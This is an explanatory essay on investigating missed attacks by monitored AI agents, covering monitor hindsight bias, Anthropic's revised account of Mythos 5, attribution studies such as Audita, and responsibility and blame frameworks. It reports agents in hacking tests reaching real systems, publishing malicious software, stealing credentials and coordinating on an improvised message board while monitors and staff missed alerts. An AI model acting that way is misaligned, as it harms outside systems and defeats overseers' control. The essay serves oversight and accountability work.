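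A fairer test would use the monitor as it was on the day of the attack, with the same threshold and audit budget. It would also run the monitor on ordinary work from the same weeks to count false alarms. Anthropic's older classifiers are better evidence than its new live monitors because nobody designed them with these incidents in mind.

An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, but the test continued. Under its new rules, the company expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the failure to act more directly than a better monitor would.

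Hindsight distorts judgements of people as well. Anyone who knows about Hugging Face will find it hard to imagine reading the June 27 alert without that knowledge. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the on-call staff may have seen many alarming but harmless alerts. But they had already learned that agents were using an improvised message board, which was a reason for concern whatever happened later.

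Investigators can reduce the bias by mixing the same alert with others from that month and giving them to experienced responders who don't know the outcome. If most of them would have stopped the test, the original decision was poor by the standards of the time. If hardly any would have, the investigators should look harder at the on-call staff's training and rules.

### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

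The seven questions deal with why nobody stopped the agent. Investigators also have to explain why it attacked, and Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks.

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. Anthropic based this view on the models' written reasoning, which often described the real systems they found as part of a simulation. The models had been told that they had no internet access. On August 31, Anthropic described an operational security failure and two alignment issues. By September 9, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued the task recklessly. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed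 based only on what Claude said.

Much of the new evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results that the original had received during the attack. The copies saw each result separately, without context, and judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in 1% of its actions and as part of a simulation in 72%.

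Part of the gap between 79% and 1% comes from the method. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The 72% figure is more informative because in those cases the model did address the question, and it usually gave the opposite answer from the copies.

Anthropic also edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. At one of these points, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when the edited evidence included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet. This suggests that a false belief was not the whole explanation, because weakening that belief should then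 have made the model more cautious.

A third method, which translates a model's internal activity into words, gave some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. Anthropic considers this evidence weak because the method can produce false descriptions.

The reruns also made one encouraging incident look less reassuring. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that its most recent model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When the company reran the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It may have stopped in the original run by luck, which a single transcript could not have shown.

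These experiments have weaknesses too. Other AI models graded most of the answers, and the reruns began partway through an attack, so the model's earlier actions may have pushed it to continue. Still, the reruns provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model says about itself.

The September conclusion is also narrower than "misaligned" might suggest, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. The configuration error and the models' recklessness both contributed to the incidents, and how much each contributed is a separate question.

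Anthropic also looked into why the model behaved unusually poorly, and thinks one of its own decisions probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. It chose the version without them, largely because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake made with imperfect information. Investigators who look only at why an attack got past the monitor would not find this decision in the monitoring logs, or learn who made it.

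Anthropic published its July account quickly to disclose the incidents, which was reasonable. But a company in that position should call its first explanation provisional and say what evidence would change it. It should be especially careful with an explanation from the agent under investigation.

### Can a model find the responsible agent?

The agents in the OpenAI incident exchanged about 70,000 messages, too many for a few investigators to study closely. Investigators will probably want an AI model to find the agent and the step where things went wrong, a task researchers call automated failure attribution.

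The 2025 benchmark Who&When tests this with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) reports that the benchmark's best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Newer models may do better, and so may investigators with fuller records. Arslan cites a 2026 benchmark in which complete records of the agents' work improved attribution by up to 76% over records of their outputs alone. A company should therefore keep complete logs and treat a tool's answer about which agent or step was responsible as a place to start reading them.

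Arslan's own study, from September 2026, tested a different weakness. Six agents handled successive steps in a simulated supply chain, and each filed a report. In some runs, Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, and an AI auditor then had to identify that step. The agents' reports could include a guess about which step it was.

The auditor mostly repeated the agents' guesses. In one version of the chain, when none of the agents had named the right step, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 20% for picking one of the five steps at random. The same auditor found it in 60.3% of these cases when given the original documents instead of the agents' reports. When there was no fault but an agent had reported one, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% or 62.6% of cases, depending on which model ran the chain.

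The auditor accused nobody in the 7,996 runs with no fault and no alarm from any agent. This was the correct result, so it is weak support for Arslan's reading that the auditor rarely starts an accusation of its own. The 4.1% is better evidence that the auditor relays findings instead of checking them.

Arslan then deleted the agents' guesses from the reports and changed nothing else. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% where the guesses had been wrong, but fell from 70.5% to 55.7% where they had included the right step. Whether to hide the guesses therefore depends on how often they are right. In a second simulation, based on software delivery, hiding wrong guesses helped even more, and hiding correct ones did not clearly reduce accuracy. Wrong guesses also misled stronger auditors, including GPT-5.

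Both simulations were artificial, and Arslan had not planned the deletion test when the study began. But the same problem could easily arise after a missed attack. The monitor's explanation, the reviewer's note and the on-call engineer's summary all contain conclusions that may be wrong. The company can have one investigator, human or AI, work from the raw logs without seeing those conclusions while another works from the full file. If the two disagree, someone should recheck the logs.

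## Divide the causes among monitor, budget and designers

Once investigators find where an attack got through, people will want to know how much the monitor, the audit budget and the arrangement's designers each contributed to the miss. Several methods can quantify these contributions, but they measure different things.

### The but-for test names too many causes or none

Courts in the English-speaking world usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a person's action. Suppose the monitor ranked an agent's leak of customer records 150th for review, within the old budget of 200 reviews but outside the new budget of 100, and that a reviewer would have recognised the leak. Without the agent's action, there would have been no leak. If the monitor had scored the action high enough, or the budget had not been cut, someone would have read it in time. The agent's action,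 the monitor's score and the budget cut all pass the test, so it can't be used to single out one cause.

Many more remote conditions also pass the but-for test, such as the engineer's decision to give the agent that task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, though hardly anyone would call it a cause.

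In other cases, nothing qualifies as a cause under the but-for test. Suppose the company halts its agent only if two people agree to halt it, and both wrongly vote to let it continue. If either had voted to halt, the other's vote would still have kept the agent running, so neither vote caused the miss under the test. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts treat each fire as a cause and hold whoever culpably started it liable.

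One replacement is the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each fire and each vote counts as a cause under this test. But the test gives only a yes or a no, and courts don't always apply this reasoning. When two people each neglect a duty to prevent some harm, and either lapse would have been enough for it to happen, courts mostly hold neither liable. Legal fault therefore has to be settled separately from causation.

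The but-for question can also be hard to answer. The encyclopedia discusses a case in which someone destroys a tugboat's life preserver and a crewman later drowns. A court has to decide whether anyone would have thrown the life preserver soon enough, far enough and close enough to the man to save him. Investigators of a missed attack similarly have to guess whether a reviewer would have recognised it. If reviewers recognise 70% of the attacks they read, investigators can say only that the budget cut removed a 70% chance of catching the leak. Some courts accept a lost chance of this kind when certainty is impossible.

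The question is also vague, because removing the monitor's score means replacing it with another. With 100 reviews available, a slightly higher score might have moved the leak from 150th to 120th, still too low to be reviewed, whereas a score that moved it to 90th would have led to a review. Investigators should therefore specify the replacement score, such as the one a particular alternative monitor gives the same action.

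### Count what else would have had to change

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes or no with a number from 0 to 1. If something was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on this one. If it was not a cause, its degree is 0.

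Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have had to switch before a single vote decided the result, so each voter's k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

The same calculation shows how an arrangement's design affects responsibility for a miss. Suppose a monitor and a reviewer both examine an action and wrongly let it through.

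| Design | If only one of them had objected | k | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop an action alone | The attack would have failed | 0 | 1 |
| Both must object to stop an action | The attack would still have succeeded | 1 | 1/2 |

If either check can stop the action alone, the attack succeeds only when both fail, so correcting one failure is enough to prevent it. If both checks must object to stop the action, one failure lets the attack through, so when both have failed, correcting only one doesn't prevent it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a similar difference between forest fires, where wet wood may need both a lightning strike and a dropped match to burn, but dry wood needs only one.

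These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares. Where either check could have stopped the attack, they add up to 2, and with three such checks they would add up to 3. The degrees of the 11 unanimous voters add up to 11/6. The two halves in the table add up to 1 only by coincidence, and a company that used them to split a compensation bill would have no way to split the bill under the other design. A degree of 1 means that correcting this one failure would have been enough, though the other failures can still have mattered.

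A person's degree of responsibility can also fall because the arrangement has become worse. If a company requires ten people to agree before anyone can halt the agent, and all ten fail to object, each has a degree of only 1/10. When everyone's degree is low, investigators should ask who designed the rule.

### The answer depends on what the model includes

To work out k, investigators have to list what could have been different and say how each of these things affects the others. Halpern (2014) accepts that two closely related models can give different answers about whether something was a cause. He regards this as an advantage, because people then argue about which model describes the world better.

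Suppose the monitor scored an attack too low for it to reach the reviewer, and later tests show that the reviewer would have approved it anyway. In a simple model, these count as two failures, either of which was enough for the miss, so the monitor and the reviewer get 1/2 each, even though the reviewer never saw the action.

Chockler and Halpern address this problem with an example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. If the model includes only who threw, both children are causes. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy has a degree of 1/2 and Billy has 0. Likewise, if investigators add to their model whether the action reached the reviewer, the reviewer's degree drops to 0. The reviewer's poor judgement is still worth fixing, because it could cause the next miss.

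The budget's degree of responsibility also depends on the model. Suppose the leak had ranked 900th, so that neither 100 nor 200 reviews would have reached it. If the model allows the monitor only two scores, the actual one and one that puts the leak in the top 100, the budget never makes a difference and its degree is 0. If the model also allows a score that puts the leak 150th, that one change would have made the budget cut decisive, and the budget's degree rises to 1/2. Whoever builds the model can therefore make the head of engineering look more or less responsible without changing any fact about the day. The investigators should publish their list of alternatives with the result and say which were realistic.

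These degrees of responsibility also don't account for what each person knew. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the rest have 0. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages a marksman's responsibility over the situations he thought possible, so each of the ten gets 1/10. If ten reviewers rush through their parts of the queue and one happens to get the attack, that reviewer's degree of responsibility may be 1, but the other nine behaved just as badly.

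### Split a shortfall between the monitor and the budget

To decide what to improve, a company needs to divide the shortfall in its catch rate into shares that add up to the whole. It can do this by working out, over many attacks, how much of the shortfall comes from the monitor and how much from the budget.

The formula for the catch rate gave 14% for the arrangement as built, 46% with a better monitor, 37% with a budget of 1,000 reviews instead of 100, and 75% with both. Making both improvements adds 61 percentage points. The better monitor adds 32 points if it comes first and 38 if it comes second. The larger budget adds 23 points if it comes first and 29 if it comes second.

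The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the results of joint work, takes the average over the possible orders:

- monitor: (32 + 38)/2 = 35 points
- budget: (23 + 29)/2 = 26 points

Together, the two improvements add 6 points more than their separate gains combined, and the method splits this extra equally between them. The other 25% of attacks would get through even with both improvements, so the method assigns none of these to either one.

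The same method can include the designers. At the earlier rates of reviewer error and delay, the arrangement stops about 8% of attacks. If the designers had made the agent wait for approval before any flagged action, no attack would have succeeded because of delay. With that change and the improvements to the monitor and budget, the company would have stopped about 53%. Averaged over the six possible orders of making the three changes, the monitor accounts for about 22 points of the difference, the budget for 16 and holding actions for approval for 6.

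Dividing blame by the Shapley value means accepting three conditions, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) set out in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. The shares must add up to the total blame, renaming the parties must not change them, and a party that contributes more to every possible group must not get a smaller share. Only the Shapley value meets all three.

The requirement that the shares add up is open to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount in each. Cooper would probably object to splitting the 6 extra points equally, since they exist only because the company has both improvements. The dispute here concerns 6 of the 61 points, but it would concern all 61 if neither the monitor nor the budget achieved anything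 without the other.

The choice of alternatives is a larger problem. The budget gets 26 points when its 100 reviews are compared with 1,000. But the head of engineering only halved the budget, and compared with the original 200 reviews, it gets about 7 points and the monitor about 34. Anyone who reports a Shapley share therefore has to report the alternatives used to calculate it.

The method also assigns half to the monitor and half to the reviewer in both designs in the earlier table. This split is useful for dividing costs between them, but it doesn't show whether improving one check would have been enough to stop the attack.

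A monitor's Shapley share of the shortfall can rise even when the monitor improves. Suppose its developer tunes it for small budgets. With 100 reviews, it now catches 20% of attacks instead of 14%, but with 1,000 it catches only 25% instead of 37%. The company has 100 reviews, so the monitor now works better for the company. Yet the monitor's share rises from 35 points to 38, because a larger budget would make up for less of its weakness than before.

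Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found this problem in a simulation that resembles oversight. One agent moved through a grid, and another could override its moves, which incurred a penalty. The overriding agent performed best when it predicted its partner correctly, but the Shapley value did not give it the least blame in that case. The paper also proves that no method can avoid this problem while dividing the whole shortfall, treating equal contributors equally and giving no blame to agents who made no difference.

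A simpler method is to blame each party for the part of the shortfall it could have fixed alone. A party's blame then never rises when it performs better. But in another of their simulations, with four agents, this method assigned more blame than the total shortfall when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and none when fixing it took two agents. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise that never assigns more blame than the total shortfall but often leaves part of the shortfall unassigned.

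They also suggest that nobody should get more blame just because the evidence is uncertain, and recommend assigning each party the lowest share of the shortfall that fits the evidence. Suppose the company thinks a better monitor would have had a d′ between 2.5 and 3. At 2.5, the monitor's share is 17 points instead of 35, so the company would use 17 when assigning blame. When deciding what to buy next, it would do better to use its best estimate, because the lowest figure would make it spend too little on the monitor.

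### Include what the alternative would have cost

None of these numbers reflects how hard it would have been to do better, and they omit most of what people knew. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes the common view that an agent is morally responsible for an outcome only if the agent's action caused it (the causal condition) and the agent was aware, in some form, of the action's possible moral consequences (the epistemic condition).

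Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, combine beliefs and costs in one formula. It compares what an agent did with each alternative:

blameworthiness relative to an alternative = δ × (N − extra cost)/N

Here δ is how much the alternative would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome, according to beliefs held before the action. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than the agent's action, or zero if it would have cost less. N sets how much costs count as an excuse, and must be larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest score among the alternatives.

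They illustrate the cost term with Bob, who could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but few people would blame him. The term covers money, time, effort, distress and danger.

Suppose the deployer in the running example could have bought a better monitor for an extra cost of 10, enlarged the budget for 40, or done both for 50, and that N is 100. Assuming an attack occurs and reviewers make no errors, the options score as follows.

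| Option | Fall in the chance of a miss (δ) | Extra cost | (N − extra cost)/N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitor | 0.32 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Larger budget | 0.23 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.61 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

The deployer's blameworthiness is 0.31, the highest of the three. The score is almost as high when the only alternative considered is buying the better monitor, so most of the criticism could fairly focus on the failure to make that one cheap purchase.

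The monitor receives a score of 0 if it had no better action available. With fixed weights and settings, it always gives the same action the same score, so there is no alternative to compare with the score it gave. Its degree of responsibility for the miss can still be 1.

The former head of engineering scores lower on this formula than one might expect. If the only alternative was to keep the other 100 reviews, at an extra cost of 1, doing so would have reduced the chance of a miss by about 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.05. That may still be the highest score of anyone involved. It is low because most of the risk existed before the cut. A head of engineering who could also have bought the better monitor would score at least 0.29.

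Suppose one department chooses the monitor and another sets the budget. Friedenberg and Halpern extend the formula to groups and divide the group's score with the Shapley value. If the departments could have coordinated at no cost, the deployer's score of 0.31 splits into about 0.23 for the department that chose the monitor and 0.08 for the one that set the budget. The first department's share is about three-quarters, higher than the monitor's 57% share of the shortfall, because a better monitor would have been so much cheaper.

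Scoring the group first prevents members from escaping blame just because none of them could have changed the outcome alone. In the paper's example, 100 fishermen each expect at least ten of the others to overfish, which is enough to kill off the lake's fish. Each concludes that restraint would achieve nothing, and each scores close to 0 for the collapse, although together they could have prevented it. Two departments can excuse themselves in the same way if a better monitor and more reviewers are each useless without the other. The group's score depends on how hard it would have been for its members to agree, so they have little excuse if a short meeting would have been enough.

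### Who fixes N, and whose beliefs count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the choice of N depends on the situation and is partly subjective. That choice greatly affects the result here. With N at 60, the deployer's blameworthiness is 0.27, based on the better monitor alone. With N at 1,000, it is 0.58, and the deployer should have made both improvements. As N grows, the score approaches 0.61, the full difference the deployer could have made.

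The deployer shouldn't choose N after a miss, because a small N makes the deployer's costs look like a better excuse. A regulator could set N for each kind of harm, or the company's board could do so before the agent starts work. N has to be larger for more serious harms, because the rest of the formula deals only with the probability of harm. Otherwise, the deployer would score the same for exposing every customer's records as for wasting an hour of computing time.

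The figure of 0.31 also assumes that an attack occurs. If the deployer reasonably believed the chance of an attack was only 1%, its score for the miss falls to about 0.003. Investigators can use either version, as long as they use the same one for everyone they compare.

A manager who was sure that the monitor caught everything scores 0 if judged by their own beliefs, since no alternative seemed likely to help. For a driver who feels safe to drive after several beers, or a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the beliefs the person should have had. The formula accepts any set of beliefs, so it doesn't determine what a manager should have known. That is easy to decide if the red team warned the manager in writing, but harder if only a few specialists had heard of the weakness.

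The formula can work for wilful ignorance even when it uses the manager's own beliefs. Suppose a manager suspects that the monitor is weak and refuses a test so as not to find out. Investigators can score the refusal as a separate decision. If the manager thought there was a 50% chance that the test would lead to both improvements, ordering it would have lowered the expected chance of a miss by about 0.31. The test costs 5 and carries a 50% chance of spending another 50, so the expected extra cost is 30. With N at 100, the refusal scores about 0.21.

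If the manager never suspected anything, this approach fails, and only the beliefs they should have had can make them blameworthy. The formula also gives the same score to two managers with the same beliefs when one refused the test to keep an excuse and the other refused it to save time. Many people would judge the first more harshly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, so investigators who care about the difference will have to report intention separately too.

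For a group, it is less clear whose beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest using either one member's beliefs or the beliefs that society thinks a reasonable person should have had. After a miss, it is probably better to use what a competent deployer would have believed, because otherwise a company could lower its score by keeping the relevant facts in different departments.

### Report duty, breach, causation and harm separately

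Reporting the parts separately avoids forcing all of this into a single number. *Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) describes a system that does this for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. The system reports which duties each party had, whether the party breached them, how much the breach or other conduct contributed to the outcome, and how much harm resulted.

Audita depends on records the parties create as they work. Each message carries its sender's digital signature, the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. The system seals the messages so that later changes can be detected. After an accident, it first sets aside commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It grades the rest with a variant of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, so the degrees "need not sum to one". Finally, it reruns the events with each supposed cause removed in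 turn and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

A missing action can also be a cause. If a supervisor had a duty to halt a machine and didn't, Audita treats the missing halt like any other event. This matters for oversight because an event log doesn't record a halt that nobody ordered.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the leak that ranked 150th, the company had a written rule against cutting the budget below 200 without the red team's agreement. A report in this form might look like this.

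| Party | Duty | Breach | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Keep customer records inside the company | Yes | 1 |
| The monitor | Score actions as its specification requires | No | 1 |
| The reviewers | Read from the top of the queue until the budget runs out | No | 0 |
| The former head of engineering | Keep the budget at 200 unless the red team agrees | Yes | 1 |

The harm in every row is the leak of customer records. The monitor was a cause but breached no duty, and the reviewers were not a cause. If the reviewers had also skipped a training session unrelated to the leak, the report could record that breach and still give them a degree of 0.

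Without the written rule, the head of engineering would not have breached any duty, though the cut would have contributed just as much. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causes the same, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. A company can therefore make its own decisions look faultless by never writing down who must halt the agent or how far the budget may be cut. Investigators should ask what duties a careful company would have set, as well as which ones this company had.

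### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. In each team, a planner gave the problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen put faults into some runs and measured how far each method's division of responsibility was from the correct one, where 0 was a perfect score.

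| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time to see whether the failure disappears | 0.408 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 |
| Audita, given the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure by doing its duty. A method that names only the solver leaves out a cause in nearly every case. The aggregator is much like a reviewer who approves an attack.

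Du and Chen also simulated a set of robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. Audita divided responsibility correctly in all five types of accident. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed nobody, whereas the language models always blamed someone, even though the instructions allowed "none" as an answer. Arslan's AI auditor, by contrast, blamed nobody when there was no fault and no alarm. A model may name a culprit because it has been told that harm occurred.

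Another set of 74 accidents is closer to a missed attack. A robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had issued the required halt. Audita assigned responsibility only to the missing halt. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of suspects included whoever had failed to issue the halt. Investigators who use a model to read the logs should therefore give it a list of everyone who could have stopped the agent, including people who don't appear in the logs.

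These results are weaker evidence than the perfect scores suggest. Du and Chen worked out the correct answers using the same definition of responsibility as Audita, with duties included. The tests therefore show that Audita calculates responsibility accurately under that definition, but not that the definition is the right way to judge people. Shapley shares are meant to add up to the whole, so they will score badly against degrees of responsibility that don't. Even so, with the smallest language model, their error was 0.041, compared with 0.111 for Audita. On existing logs that nobody could rerun, Audita's method named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the language models did.

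The guarantees also rest on three assumptions that a company investigating a missed attack may not be able to meet.

- **Investigators can rerun the events exactly.** This requires fixed model weights and settings. With models that a vendor hosts, the results are only statistical. Nobody can rerun a human reviewer, so a company would have to estimate from planted cases what the reviewer would have done.
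- **All influence between the parties passes through the record.** When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, Audita lost sight of 0.157 of the responsibility, though it didn't shift any of it to innocent parties. In the Hugging Face incident, agents coordinated on a message board that they had improvised.
- **Nobody steals a signing key.** The agents in that incident did steal credentials.

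Even when all three hold, a dishonest participant can arrange events so that an innocent participant becomes a genuine cause. All 600 simulated attempts raised the innocent participant's degree of responsibility to 1, but Audita never found that participant culpable, because the participant had breached no duty. This is a strong reason not to treat a high degree of responsibility as proof of fault after an attack by an untrusted model.

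Calculation time is also a limit, because it doubles with each additional possible cause. Audita can handle about eight causes in one second, so 20 would take more than an hour. All the evidence comes from simulations. Du and Chen intend the output to inform human and legal judgement, not replace it.

Audita was also designed for commands that pass between parties during an incident, but the head of engineering cut the audit budget two months before the leak, probably in a meeting or a spreadsheet. Unless the company enters such decisions in the same record, with the name of whoever made them, the report will cover the agent, the monitor and the reviewers in detail and leave out the person with the most control over the budget.

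## Decide who should answer for the miss

Even a complete account of duties, breaches and causes leaves open who owes an explanation to the customers whose records leaked. The agent and the monitor can't give one, and philosophers disagree about which of the people and companies involved owe it and whether someone always does. Who has to pay is a separate question, mostly for the law.

### The deployer could have taken precautions

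Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Neither condition requires fault.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them in a new way. He owes them an account of what he did, even if they already know that he drove carefully. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that if we fail to do what we had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, someone who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer protect the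 child, so part of the next best thing is to answer to the parents.

The deployer in the running example meets both conditions. It gave the agent its task and its access to customer records, and it had a duty to protect those records. It would therefore have to answer to its customers for the miss even if the red team had approved the smaller budget and every reviewer had worked well.

The two conditions fit the other parties less well, because Kiener sets aside responsibility for omissions. Most people involved in a miss failed to do something, such as read the action or buy a better monitor. The argument for holding them responsible probably has to rely more on their duties. If reviewers were supposed to read an action and didn't, they should explain why, whether or not the omission counts as a cause.

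The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes the opportunity to act in the moment from the earlier opportunity to take precautions. A company that learns of a leak a week later could not have interrupted the transfer, but it had months to choose the monitor, the audit budget and the files the agent could open. This reply is convincing for data leaks, which any company with customer records has reason to guard against. It would be weaker for a kind of harm that nobody could have connected with a coding agent.

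The company may be able to answer for the miss without admitting a mistake. It might justify the budget by showing that it was adequate. It might concede that the budget was too small but offer the excuse that it could not reasonably have known. It might also show that its agent didn't send the file. However, it can't end the matter by saying that nobody understands why the monitor gave the action a middling score. Baum and colleagues base the right to demand an answer on the interests that the deployer had to protect, so customers keep that right even if a technical explanation is impossible.

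Baum and colleagues developed this view for one person who supervises one or more agents. They leave out cases where an institution or several people supervise, but most deployers are companies with several people involved. The successor to the head of engineering can speak for the company without having made any of the decisions, but the theory doesn't specify how a company should choose its spokesperson or who must pay compensation.

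### Somebody has to understand the arrangement

A second position comes from the theory of meaningful human control, which philosophers have applied to autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Under its tracing condition, as Baum and colleagues summarise it, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

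In a company, this knowledge is often spread across several people. The monitor's vendor may know that the monitor gives data transfers low scores, the head of engineering knows that the team reads 100 actions a day, and the security staff know which files the agent can open. Unless someone has put these facts together, nobody knows that the agent could send out customer records with little chance of review. The former head of engineering may have met the condition after reading the red team's warning. The successor, who had been in the job for a day, almost certainly hadn't.

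If nobody meets the tracing condition, the company had a problem before the attack, and whoever approved the deployment should explain why nobody met it. The condition is therefore more useful as a test before launch than as a way to assign blame afterwards. The company could ask the person in charge what share of attacks the whole arrangement stops, which kinds it usually misses and how they would halt the agent that same day. If the arrangement stops about 8% of attacks and the person says 90%, because the monitor caught that many in a test with a low threshold, they don't understand the arrangement.

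The company risks giving someone the title without the knowledge or the power to do the job. Baum and colleagues warn that documents and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control. They argue that if a company can't make a high-risk agent properly overseeable, it should delay the deployment. This standard is demanding, because even the people who train today's models can't fully explain how those models behave. It is more realistic to expect a deployer to know the arrangement's measured catch rates and the limits of those measurements.

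### Perhaps nobody is to blame

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can't in principle predict what the machines will do, and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. Society would have to either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

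Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

- **Culpability:** everyone involved may have a good excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** people may be unable to explain what they did because they relied on a system that they don't understand.
- **Public accountability:** citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public body that uses AI.
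- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

A missed attack can involve the first gap without the second. If no specialist could have foreseen the attack, there may be nobody to blame. The company can still explain why it chose this monitor and this budget, even if it can't explain the monitor's score.

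Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced culpability gaps long before machine learning. When many people each make a small contribution, each may truthfully say they could not have predicted or prevented the result. Investigators should be wary of this excuse when the organisation itself made it true. If the company kept the red team's findings from the people who set the budget, whoever arranged that may be to blame even though the people who set the budget are not.

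Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that when nobody can be blamed, people who can count on an excuse will take less care, victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and anger will fall on a scapegoat. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only if responsibility is both missing and needed. If the company has to explain itself to the people it harmed, he sees no clear need to blame someone as well, unless its answers reveal fault. His reply is persuasive when nobody could have foreseen the attack. But having to explain a large leak burdens a company much less than the leak harms its customers, so answerability alone may give it too little reason to spend money on prevention. A duty to pay compensation would give it more reason to do so.

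*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a harder case, an AI that keeps operating without human oversight and has no identifiable owner or guardian. Its victims may find no person or company to hold responsible. The coding agent's victims can at least start with its deployer, which chose the agent, pays for it and can halt it.

### When the reviewer or supplier is at fault

The most familiar position is that whoever was negligent should answer for the miss. Baum and colleagues allow for this in their own account. If the person in charge skips an inspection or does it carelessly, they can be blamed. If that person does everything reasonable but the system fails to follow its instructions, the system's provider has to answer.

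Suppose a reviewer opens the action that leaked the records, reads it and marks it as harmless. That single error is weak evidence of negligence. Say that careful reviewers overlook 30% of the attacks they read, careless ones overlook 60%, and one reviewer in ten is careless. After one overlooked attack, the chance that the reviewer is careless rises only from 10% to about 18%, so investigators need evidence about how the reviewer worked. A log showing that the reviewer closed the file after four seconds would be much stronger evidence of negligence than the error, unless the reviewer's quota allowed only four seconds for each action.

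A supplier that hid a known weakness in its monitor is also at fault. But if the supplier published the monitor's poor results with newer agents and advised against using it with them, it has a good defence against a deployer that ignored the advice.

The positions give different answers in three versions of the running example.

| Position | Budget halved despite a warning | Smaller budget tested and found sufficient | Reviewer approves the action after four seconds |
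|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable without fault | The company | The company | The company, and the reviewer for their own part |
| Tracing condition | The former head of engineering, if they understood the risk | Whoever understood the tests and accepted their limits | Whoever understood how the reviews worked in practice |
| Responsibility gap | No gap, because somebody is to blame | Possibly a gap in blame | No gap if the reviewer or whoever set the quota was careless |
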